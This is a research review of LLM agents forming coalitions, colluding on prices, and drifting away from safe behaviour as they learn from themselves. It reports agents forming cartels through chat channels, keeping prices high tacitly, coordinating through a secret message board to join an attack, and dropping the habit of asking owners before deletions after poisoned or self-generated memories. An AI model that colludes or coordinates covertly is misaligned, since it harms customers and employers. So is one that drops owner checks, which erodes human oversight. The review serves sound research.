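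When the experimenters shuffled the labels so that a Qwen agent might appear as Gemma, the agents still clustered by label. They also did so when the labels were colours such as teal and coral. In the cooperative tasks, labelled groups needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

These factions were not coalitions in the sense used here, because no agent gained by supporting its own label and the whole group succeeded or failed together. The labels may have just given agents an easy way to decide whom to contact and whose vote to copy, much as a convention does. To test for a coalition, an experimenter could reward agents more for working with outsiders. Agents that had grouped together for gain should switch, while agents that only preferred their own label might not.

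Such a preference could still help a coalition form. In the contest for the contract, every pair is equally good, so A and B might choose each other just because both have a blue label. If they then shared what they learned with each other and no one else, the arbitrary label could end up giving them a real advantage.

### When the members keep improving

Improvement can make a stable arrangement unstable. Guo and colleagues give an example with one skill, in which a strong agent scores 1 and a weak agent scores 0.4. Alone, the strong agent gets 0.85 and the weak agent gets 0.25. Together, each gets about 0.32. The weak agent therefore joins the strong one, the strong one leaves, and the weak one follows, so no arrangement is Nash-stable.

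This chase depends on how strong the better agent is. If it scored 0.8, each would get about 0.22 by working together, so the weak agent would stay where it was. Once the strong agent passes about 0.87, the weak agent gains by joining it and the arrangement becomes unstable, even though the weak agent has not changed. If the strong agent could refuse newcomers, the two would remain apart.

Sharing experience can have the opposite effect and make an alliance harder to break. Suppose A and B learn from each other until they can earn 200 together, while either of them can still earn only 90 with C. If they take 100 each, C can't make a better offer. In general, their alliance can withstand offers from C if

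v(AB) ≥ v(AC) + v(BC),

provided that C adds nothing to the pair and can earn nothing alone. Here the left side is 200 and the right side is 180.

But B could take what it learned from A to its next partner. If those skills let B and C earn 150, C could offer B 110 and keep 40. A coalition of learners is therefore more secure when members keep its advantages only by staying, for example because leaving ends their access to a shared skill library. Members also have a reason to hold back from a partner that is about to become indispensable, since that partner could then demand almost everything.

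Self-modification can also make promises unreliable. If B agrees to an equal split and then rewrites its harness, the new version may have lost its record of the agreement or may no longer be inclined to keep it. A's experience with the old version is weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

### Agreements written in code

Agents could make their promises more reliable by letting one another read their code. Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing what to do. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

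The two coders could both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, write up my repairs. Otherwise, keep them to myself." Both coders then write up their repairs, and each solves six tasks. If one coder submits anything else, the other doesn't write up its repairs, and the coder that switched can solve at most five. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the two meet only once.

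This rule would fail if an agent changed even a variable name. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. An agent could then rewrite itself and still have its partner's cooperation, as long as the proof still held. In theory, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

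Proofs of this kind are hard to apply to language-model agents, because their behaviour depends largely on weights that nobody can read like ordinary code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of one another's policies. These interpretations can be wrong, and an agent might write its policy to mislead the model interpreting it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand strategies written as code. Models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when revealing class names were removed, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled.

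Agents running on Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other in runs of ten matches. After each match, both agents saw the other's code and the results, and wrote new programs for the next one. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first match, and much less after that. By the end, they mainly responded to what the opponent had done, as strategies in an ordinary repeated game do. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that readable code sustained cooperation.

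Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which agents would spread if higher earners left more copies. They compared agents told to cooperate, to deceive where useful, or to maximise their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins, the payoff maximisers always took over. They did not actually replace any agents, and their calculation did not allow new types to appear.

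Agents that can read each other's code still face the problem of the three-agent contract. A and B could publish programs that split the prize equally and ignore C. But program equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing its program alone, so B and C could still gain by rewriting theirs together. A and B's agreement would be safer if rewriting took time and A could see it happening.

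### Whether coalitions last

No study has yet shown lasting coalitions forming among agents that modify themselves. Guo and colleagues let agents choose partners, but the agents' abilities never changed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents rewrote their programs, but only two played at a time, so they could not form a coalition that excluded another agent. *Agents of Change* (2025) had agents rewrite their own prompts and code to get better at the board game Settlers of Catan, but left negotiation between agents to future work.

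Agents have banded together outside such experiments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately organised themselves through a secret message board, and that roughly 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

A direct test would need at least three self-improving agents that could choose whom to share their notes with and change partners. The experimenter would copy the agents that earned the most and compare the resulting population with one in which agents were copied at random. If the same alliances lasted through several rewrites of their members, even when outsiders made better offers, immediate gain alone would not explain them. Repeating the test with agents that could not read one another's code would show whether the alliances depended on transparency.

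## When cooperation between agents becomes collusion

Collusion is cooperation among agents against the interests of the people they are meant to serve or the parties they are meant to compete with. For example, if two agents bidding for an employer's contract share their planned prices, they may both earn more, but the employer pays more. Coding agents that share notes on their repairs are not colluding in this sense, because their employer gets more bugs fixed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls collusion "undesirable cooperation", and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes it as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society.

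By this definition, whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on who loses from it. An agent that keeps quiet about another agent's mistake is cooperating with that agent, but it is also colluding against their employer.

### Three routes to the same high price

Suppose two shops, A and B, each leave their pricing to an agent, and the agents can't message each other. Every day, each agent sets a high or a low price. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's profit for the day and the second is B's.

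| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A charges the low price** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

Customers are better off when both agents charge the low price. On any single day the agents face a social dilemma, so competition should keep prices down.

The agents meet every day, though. Suppose each charges the high price until the other cuts, and then charges the low price for good. An agent that never cuts earns 10 a day. An agent that cuts earns 14 once and 6 a day afterwards. If δ is the weight an agent gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's, keeping the high price pays when

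10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ ½.

Agents that give enough weight to future profit can keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. The agents are still coordinating, because each one sets its price based on how it expects the others to respond.

Agents that can talk to each other might agree on a price openly. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, simulated sellers were told to maximise profit and given an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels. One agent wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle".

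Both shops might also charge high prices without coordinating. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that rely on the same pre-trained model and so share its bias. Selection can have a similar effect. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, whole populations of agents changed in the same direction, although no agent had any information about the others. Such parallel behaviour is not cooperation, so it is not collusion, even if customers pay just as much.

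An experimenter can test what is keeping the price up by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how the other responds. If the other agent cuts its own price for a while and then raises it again, the threat of retaliation could be keeping prices high. If the other agent leaves its price unchanged, the first agent could have been earning 14 a day all along by charging less, but had failed to notice.

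Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, argue that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes price cuts unprofitable, so high prices alone do not prove it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a broader definition that includes any above-competitive prices learning algorithms reach without a human designing that outcome.

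### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Two programs each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices both had charged in the previous period. Each program kept a table of 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, which estimated the long-run profit from each price after every possible pair of previous prices. After each period, it adjusted one entry using the profit it had just made. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes experimented at random, less often over time.

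They measured the result on a scale that later studies also use:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ).

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the competitive profit that sellers earn in a one-period equilibrium, and πᴹ is what they would earn if a monopolist set all the prices. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. The programs reached a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to the earlier price. Programs that gave little weight to future profit (δ = 0.35) reached only 0.16, and programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish anyone, also gained little.

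These programs learned very slowly. In a typical setting they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or more than 2,000 years if each period were a day. Some economists also suspect that such programs set high prices only because they stop experimenting too soon. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, report a case that fits this suspicion. Two copies of a learning program called UCB kept their prices near the maximum, although each learned only from its own profits and not from its rival's price.

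Language models don't need the long training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own results, and wrote plans and insights for its future self. Only these notes and the price history changed between periods. Fish and colleagues instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning retaliation or price wars, and didn't tell them that their rival was a computer.

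Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts Fish and colleagues tried. One prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. The other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, and prices were lower than under the first. The main result also held with GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of retaliation contributed to the high prices. They rewound a simulation, replaced one agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, and reran the simulation from that point. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had the first time. Agents also tended to raise or lower their prices after a rival did, though this effect faded over several periods. These results are good evidence that the agents were tacitly coordinating, rather than that two copies of GPT-4 were just choosing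 similar prices.

The strength of the effect depends on the model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Average prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt but only 29% with the second.

### One adviser for two sellers

In those experiments, a person wrote the agents' standing instructions and did not change them. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), an optimiser, itself a language model, rewrote them. Two GPT-5.2 agents sold competing products in four simulated markets, for 30 periods in each. They could see each other's prices but not each other's costs, sales or profits. The optimiser then read both agents' records and revised a page of advice that both agents received. Tian repeated this three times. Each revision replaced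 the one before, so there was no selection among versions. Tian told the optimiser not to mention specific prices or use the advice to share secrets.

The sellers' total profit hardly changed, but their prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would have earned under a monopoly (p = 0.03, comparing the original agents with those with the third revision). The pattern also appeared in four markets that were not used during optimisation.

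Two sellers could coordinate their prices by following the same advice. Its second revision recommended keeping a steady gap to competitors' prices and "ratcheting" upward when those prices drifted up. If both agents do this, each price increase by one gives the other a reason to raise its own. The third revision added that agents should avoid charging exactly the same price as a rival.

This is evidence that optimised prompts can make coordination steadier, but it does not show that they made customers worse off. The agents were already charging more than the competitive price before the optimiser changed their prompts, and they earned no more in total afterwards. Some of the advice also describes ordinary competition, such as pricing below the main group of sellers. Without a comparison in which the optimiser read scrambled records, it is hard to tell how much of the advice came from the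 results and how much from mutation bias.

The optimiser also worked for both sellers, and its task was to raise their combined profit. Two shops that hired the same consultant to do this would raise suspicion even if they never spoke to each other. Tian's result therefore applies best to rival companies that buy pricing agents from one vendor that improves its prompts using all its customers' data.

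### Whether mixed markets still collude

Real sellers use different software, have different goals and see different data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices survive such differences. Most of their sellers were agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to focus on immediate profit.

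| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

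Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that four sellers can collude much more successfully than Keppo and colleagues' result suggests. Lee used inexpensive models from four developers, with as little reasoning as each allowed, and ran every combination 20 times for 200 periods. Sellers had a strong incentive to defect, because cutting the price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held firm would raise a seller's profit for the period from 0.20 to 0.34. Even so, four agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, compared with 72% for four on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for four on DeepSeek. Four agents on GPT-5 nano captured none, but only because their prices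 drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than markets made up of only one of the same models, while mixed markets that included Claude were less collusive. Two GPT agents were enough to stop any market from settling.

In the mixed markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini agents opened with the highest prices, and the others priced a few cents below them. Once a market had settled, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut from a competitor only about one time in five.

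In an evolving population, selection may remove the agents that make collusion possible. If every seller in a mixed market copied whichever agent earned the most, DeepSeek agents would replace the Gemini agents that had been keeping the price up. The market might then resemble Lee's all-DeepSeek markets, which were much less collusive. But some collusive strategies may survive selection. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) compared six pricing strategies generated by GPT-5 mini and found two that earned nearly as much as perfect collusion. With either one, no seller could earn more by switching alone to another of the six. Neither study had sellers copy successful agents, so it remains unclear whether selection would reduce collusion or preserve it.

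Changing an agent's harness can affect collusion as much as changing its model. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, two sellers offered identical products and the cheaper one won all the customers. Agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set one price each period. They moved towards competition when they saw summaries of their own profits and periodically issued probabilities for different prices. A self-improving agent that redesigned its own memory could therefore start or stop colluding as a side effect.

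### How far simple markets can be trusted

These markets leave out much of what limits prices in practice. The sellers are usually the same from start to finish, demand is stable or changes gradually, and customers can't negotiate. In a real market, high prices attract new competitors. When Garra added a seller that set prices at random, the other agents' prices fell below the competitive benchmark for that market.

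Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that the programs coordinate. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, although such firms may differ from others in many ways. According to Keppo and colleagues, companies began using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to be available.

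Agents can also harm customers without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which sellers of two products divided the market between them without sending messages. It also cites research in which online platforms and their sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate other investors.

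### The problem of proving intent

Competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee points out, and two agents that have only watched each other's prices may not have made one. It is also unclear who is liable when no person intended to fix prices. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior US Justice Department official warning of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, as pricing algorithms spread.

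Agents leave more written evidence than most executives do, but their notes are harder to interpret. A court might treat a manager's private memo saying "avoid a price war" as a sign of intent, whereas a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its price. Fish and colleagues showed that such notes can affect prices, but a shop owner who never read them would not have formed the plan they describe. An instruction not to collude is not conclusive evidence either. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt reduced prices, but they remained above the competitive level.

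Keppo and colleagues argue that authorities can look at agents' conduct instead of their reasoning. Nobody can verify how human executives reason either, and the price is what harms customers. But conduct alone may not distinguish tacit collusion from parallel behaviour, so a rule against persistently high prices could also penalise two shops that had merely bought the same model. Given Lee's results, a rule aimed at whoever raised the price would penalise Gemini's owner, even though the owners of the DeepSeek and Claude agents made more money from the increase.

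Agents might also communicate in ways that people can't recognise, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* warns that this could make it hard even to tell an explicit agreement from a tacit one.

### Eight agents trained not to collude

The pricing agents had not been trained to avoid keeping prices high. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to refuse to collude, then tested whether they would still refuse after seeing collusion rewarded.

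Eight agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, played three rounds. Each agent started with one unit of capital, and in each round all of them decided at the same time whether to collude. If the number of colluders reached a threshold, set at two, four, six or eight agents, each colluder's capital was multiplied by 1.2. Otherwise, the colluders' capital was multiplied by 0.8, while agents that had refused kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the outcome. Only this shared history changed during the game. The weights stayed fixed, and no agent was copied or replaced.

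Before the game, Han and colleagues trained two versions of the model on 350 single decisions. They trained one with DPO, which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer one of them, in this case the refusal to collude. They trained the other with GRPO, which has the model produce several answers to the same question and reinforces the ones with higher rewards. Refusing to collude received a reward of 1.0, and colluding received 0.1.

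Training with DPO or GRPO reduced collusion at first. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the untrained model chose to collude in 76.8% of its initial decisions, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. When two or four agents were enough, collusion often succeeded early and became more common in later rounds, even among the trained agents. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost nothing by the third round.

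In one game with GRPO-trained agents and a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The three agents that initially refused, reasoning that this was safest, later colluded. Two of them cited the five successful colluders in their reasoning.

The size of the reward mattered less than the threshold. With a threshold of six, the untrained model colluded more over time only when success multiplied its capital by 1.8.

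### Where the tipping point lies

An agent's best choice depends on how many others it expects to collude. Let P be the probability that the group reaches the threshold if the agent joins in. Colluding pays on average if

1.2P + 0.8(1 − P) > 1, which simplifies to P > ½.

With a threshold of four, an agent that colludes needs at least three of the seven others to collude too. If each of the seven colludes independently with probability 0.357, the rate after GRPO, at least three will do so about 48% of the time, so refusing is slightly better. At 0.571, the rate after DPO, at least three will collude about 87% of the time, so colluding is clearly better. GRPO and DPO therefore left the agents on opposite sides of a tipping point, similar to the critical mass needed to overturn a convention.

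The same calculation gives a tipping point for each threshold:

| Threshold | Others needed | Colluding pays if each other agent colludes more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 7 | 9% |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 36% |
| 6 | 5 of 7 | 64% |
| 8 | 7 of 7 | 91% |

This helps explain why collusion rebounded at low thresholds and collapsed at high ones. It also shows that GRPO gave little protection at a threshold of four, where its 35.7% collusion rate was less than one percentage point below the tipping point. When agents start that close to the tipping point, chance in the first round can decide the outcome. If eight agents each collude with probability 0.357, four or more will collude in the first round of about 31% of games. Everyone then sees collusion succeed and has reason to expect more of it. The game that went from five colluders to eight had an unusually strong start, since five or more would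 collude in the first round only about 11% of the time.

These figures assume that the agents decide independently. Eight copies of one model reading the same history may well make the same choice, which would make a unanimous outcome more likely in either direction.

The result also depends on who shares in a success. In Han and colleagues' example prompt, "everyone" gets the 1.2 multiplier, which would include agents that refused. An agent then gains by colluding only when exactly three others do, because its own choice then decides whether the group succeeds. It loses when fewer than three do. At a collusion rate of 0.357, the chances of gaining and losing are 27% and 52%, so refusing is much better. At 0.571 they are 22% and 13%, so colluding is still better. The tipping point rises from 36% to about 46%, so GRPO would have left a wider margin of safety than the first calculation suggests.

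### Bargaining and tool use

In one of two other tests by Han and colleagues, eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number such as a city's night-time noise limit, some representing bars and the others residents. An agent broke its role if its proposal failed to move the number in its own side's direction. Heavily outnumbered agents were more likely to do this. GPT-4.1 mini and an untrained Qwen model broke their roles more often as the rounds went on, but the rate stayed low throughout for a DPO-trained version of the same Qwen model. This counts against any general claim that training wears off. A negotiator may also have good reason to compromise or to leave a number where it is, so breaking a role was not necessarily collusion.

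The other test involved one agent at a time. Models ran code less often on hard problems after up to five easy mathematics problems that didn't require it. A GRPO-trained model's use of code fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The untrained model's accuracy fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%. An agent's own experience can therefore undo a trained habit without influence from other agents.

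### Whether the eight agents were colluding

The coordination game may not have involved collusion. In the example prompt, each agent decides whether to invest a million dollars in a "shared public pool", and nobody outside the group loses anything if the investment succeeds. In the game where all eight agents eventually colluded, they described their choice as one between sharing information and keeping it. Without a victim, agents that learn to invest together are cooperating, and their training had taught them to turn down a good deal. An agent might give up a rule against investing together more readily than a rule against cheating customers. A test for collusion would need a prompt that specifies who loses when the agents gain.

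The evidence is also limited. The model was small, and three rounds give little time to see whether a group's behavior would stabilize or return to its earlier pattern. The three starting rates exactly match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, so each rate may come from a single game in each of the seven versions that Han and colleagues wrote. The training examples were single decisions, and may not have included any in which the agent had just watched others collude and profit. Training on such examples might have made the agents keep refusing to collude for longer.

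## Whether safe behaviour lasts in a population that learns from itself

In some of Han and colleagues' games, agents trained to refuse collusion began to collude after seeing its benefits, but they kept what they had learned only until the game ended. Agents that store what they learn, or retrain on it, can carry such a change into everything they do later. Drift is a gradual change in behaviour that occurs over rounds of learning without anyone choosing it.

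Suppose some coding agents delete unused files, and ask the owner first when they are unsure. An attacker could end the habit of asking by planting a note that owners have approved every deletion. Selection could end it if a developer kept copying the agents that finish the most tasks, since agents that never stop to ask finish more. Drift could end it if the agents saved notes on how they deleted files but left out asking the owner, so that agents reading the notes ask less and less.

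Random copying, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, can rule out selection as the cause of a change. Drift here includes mutation bias, though biologists usually use the word only for changes due to chance.

Learning can also preserve the effects of an attack. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to send private settings files to an outside address and to save this as the standard procedure. When a later user asks only for the standard setup, the agent sends that user's files too. Of the 21 combinations of agent and learning method tested in the paper, 15 carried harm from malicious tasks into later harmless ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey, suggests that drift could also arise without an attacker, if agents keep updates that worked on one task but are unsafe on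 others.

### Four routes to less careful behaviour

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows on each task).

Absolute Zero changes a model's weights by having it set itself coding problems and train on its attempts to solve them. Every model tested gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests afterwards, even though the practice problems contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its self-training but not afterwards. Extra safety training did little to repair the damage, raising one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe responses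 from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

Shao and colleagues tested memory by having an agent repair software for three rounds and record strategies from its attempts. They tested workflows with AFlow, a program that spent 20 rounds searching for the workflow that solved the most coding problems. The table shows how each system responded to requests for harmful code, and how much it helped to add a short instruction either to treat memories only as references or to pay attention to safety.

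| | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

With its new memories, the agent neither refused nor produced harmful code for a quarter of the requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the harm. The workflow's decline in safety is better described as a side effect of selection than as drift. AFlow's winning workflow wrote three answers and picked one, sometimes the most detailed, which for a harmful request meant more complete malicious code. AFlow scored workflows only on coding problems, so responses to harmful requests did not affect the score.

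Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved consistently for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it associated refunds with high ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses had jumped. The test was small, with ten questions at each point.

In the tests on tools, eight models wrote tools for one task and reused them in a riskier one. On average, 65.5% of attempts were unsafe, but there was no earlier rate to compare this with, so the result does not show a loss of safety. Shao and colleagues also gave agents 371 samples of public code with hidden malicious parts. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of them, which shows weakness against an attack rather than drift.

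*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of drift. Zhao and colleagues kept the weights of seven models fixed and let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only. On web tasks, the share of harmful requests that agents carried out rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced the memories with instructions of equal length, the shares were 38% and 17%, so the content of the memories caused the rise, not the longer prompt.

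The memories described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Agents that retrieved more memories at a time behaved less safely, and safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also led agents to refuse harmless requests.

### The self-evolution trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim, and make it about groups. They argue that no society of agents can combine these three properties:

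- continuous self-evolution, in which the agents keep learning from their own interactions
- complete isolation from human feedback and outside data
- unchanging safety, in which the agents stay aligned with human values throughout

Their proof treats safety as a probability distribution. For every possible output z, π\*(z) is the probability that an ideally safe agent would produce it, and nearly all of this probability belongs to safe outputs. P_t(z) is the probability that the real agents, taken together, produce z in round t. The distance between the two is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

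D(π\* ‖ P_t) = Σ π\*(z) log [π\*(z) / P_t(z)].

The divergence is 0 if the distributions match, and it grows when agents rarely produce something an ideal agent would produce often. Suppose an ideal agent would stop to ask a person in 5% of its replies and the real agents do so in 0.2%. If all other replies count as one kind, the divergence is 0.11. It rises to 0.15 if the real agents ask in 0.1% and becomes infinite if they never ask.

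In each round, the agents produce a sample of N outputs. A kind of output with probability p is missing from the sample with probability (1 − p)^N, which is substantial when p is about 1/N or less.

The agents then retrain only on that sample. Wang and colleagues assume that if a given kind of output, and anything similar to it, is missing from the sample, retraining lowers the expected probability of that kind by a fixed fraction, apart from a small error. Rare safe outputs therefore tend to become rarer. The lost probability goes either to unsafe outputs or to more common safe ones, and Wang and colleagues argue that the divergence grows in both cases.

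The proof also uses the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount that knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let Θ_t be the state of all the agents in round t. In an isolated group, the next state can depend on human standards only through the current one, so

I(π\*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π\*; Θ_t).

If an isolated group of AI agents has lost information about what people consider safe, further rounds of learning from itself cannot restore it, just as copying a photocopy cannot restore detail that the first copy lost.

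### How a rare safe response disappears

Suppose a group of coding agents writes 1,000 replies a round and retrains on them. After retraining, the agents produce each kind of reply exactly as often as it appeared in those 1,000. At first, in two replies per 1,000, the agent stops to ask a person before destroying someone's work.

The chance that a sample of 1,000 replies contains no such reply is 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. If it contains none, the agents never ask again, because later samples cannot include a reply they no longer give. Otherwise, the share of such replies in the sample becomes the starting rate for the next round. After ten rounds, these replies have disappeared from about 71% of such groups. If the agents wrote 10,000 replies a round, they would have disappeared from only about 3%.

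*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) describes total collapse, the extreme case in which successive models, each trained on the previous one's output, end up producing only a single token. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) models repeated retraining as a random walk and finds that any bias in the training step speeds up collapse.

### Whether the proof supports the claim

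Sampling is as likely to remove rare unsafe replies as rare safe ones. If two replies in 1,000 leaked a password and the rest were safe, the leaks would also disappear from 71% of groups within ten rounds. The average share of each kind of reply across many groups stays the same, so chance alone should reduce variety without increasing harm.

In the proof, this loss of variety counts as a loss of safety. A group that answered every request with the same polite refusal would be useless but mostly harmless, yet its divergence from π\* would be very large. Losing variety can still be dangerous if the group stops giving a response that a situation requires, such as asking before an irreversible deletion.

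The proof also assumes that the agents discard their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data instead of replacing it. If the coding agents kept their first 1,000 replies in the training set, every later set would contain at least two replies that ask a person, even though the group would still get no new data from outside.

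Under the data processing inequality, information cannot increase, but it need not fall, so the inequality does not fill this gap. Suppose people are equally likely to want old files kept or deleted, and a note records which they want. The note carries one bit of information. If each copy of the note has a 10% chance of reversing its meaning, the information falls to 0.53 bits after one copy and 0.32 after two. If the copying is perfect, it stays at one bit. An isolated group could therefore preserve what it knew by keeping a read-only copy of its original instructions.

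An agent can also know what people want without doing it. One that read the note correctly and always did the opposite would still have the full bit of information. The inequality has a technical problem too. Wang and colleagues define the standard, π\*, as a fixed distribution, and the mutual information between a fixed quantity and anything else is zero, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

Wang and colleagues' formal result is also weaker than the claim in their abstract. In the abstract, they call the combination of the three properties impossible, but in their corollary they conclude only that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety, and only once parts of the safe set have become rare.

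Many real populations would not meet the isolation condition. Human-written benchmarks, fixed rules that block certain outputs and human reviewers all add information about what people want. Wang and colleagues recommend outside checks, periodic resets and fresh data. If we instead count a fixed rule as part of the original system, the group remains isolated, but the rule can keep blocking the same outputs in every round.

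Self-training with an outside judge can even make a model safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model both write attacks and defend against them, while a separate safety model judged the results. The success rate of attacks on models that already had safety training fell by up to 95%.

The judge's errors then matter. Yi, Liu and colleagues (*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, 2025) studied a simple statistical model that retrains on its own output after an outside verifier has filtered it. They proved that filtering can prevent collapse, but that the model eventually converges on the verifier's judgement, including its mistakes.

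### Measurements on two closed systems

Wang and colleagues also ran two systems for 20 rounds, both with agents based on Qwen3-8B. In one, a questioner wrote problems for a solver, and both updated their weights through reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. In the other, agents discussed a topic in each round and added a summary to memory. After each round, the researchers tested the agents with 50 harmful requests, disguised by a standard method for getting around safety training, and with TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

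Both systems became easier to manipulate and less truthful. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The memory system's resistance to harmful requests declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

These results are evidence of drift, but they do not test the proof. Neither system learned by the rule the proof assumes, which fits each agent to a sample of the group's outputs. No comparison group received outside feedback or trained on human data for the same number of rounds, so further training in general, rather than isolation, may have caused the decline. The agents were also not very safe to begin with, as their starting score of 3.6 was well above the harmless score of 1.

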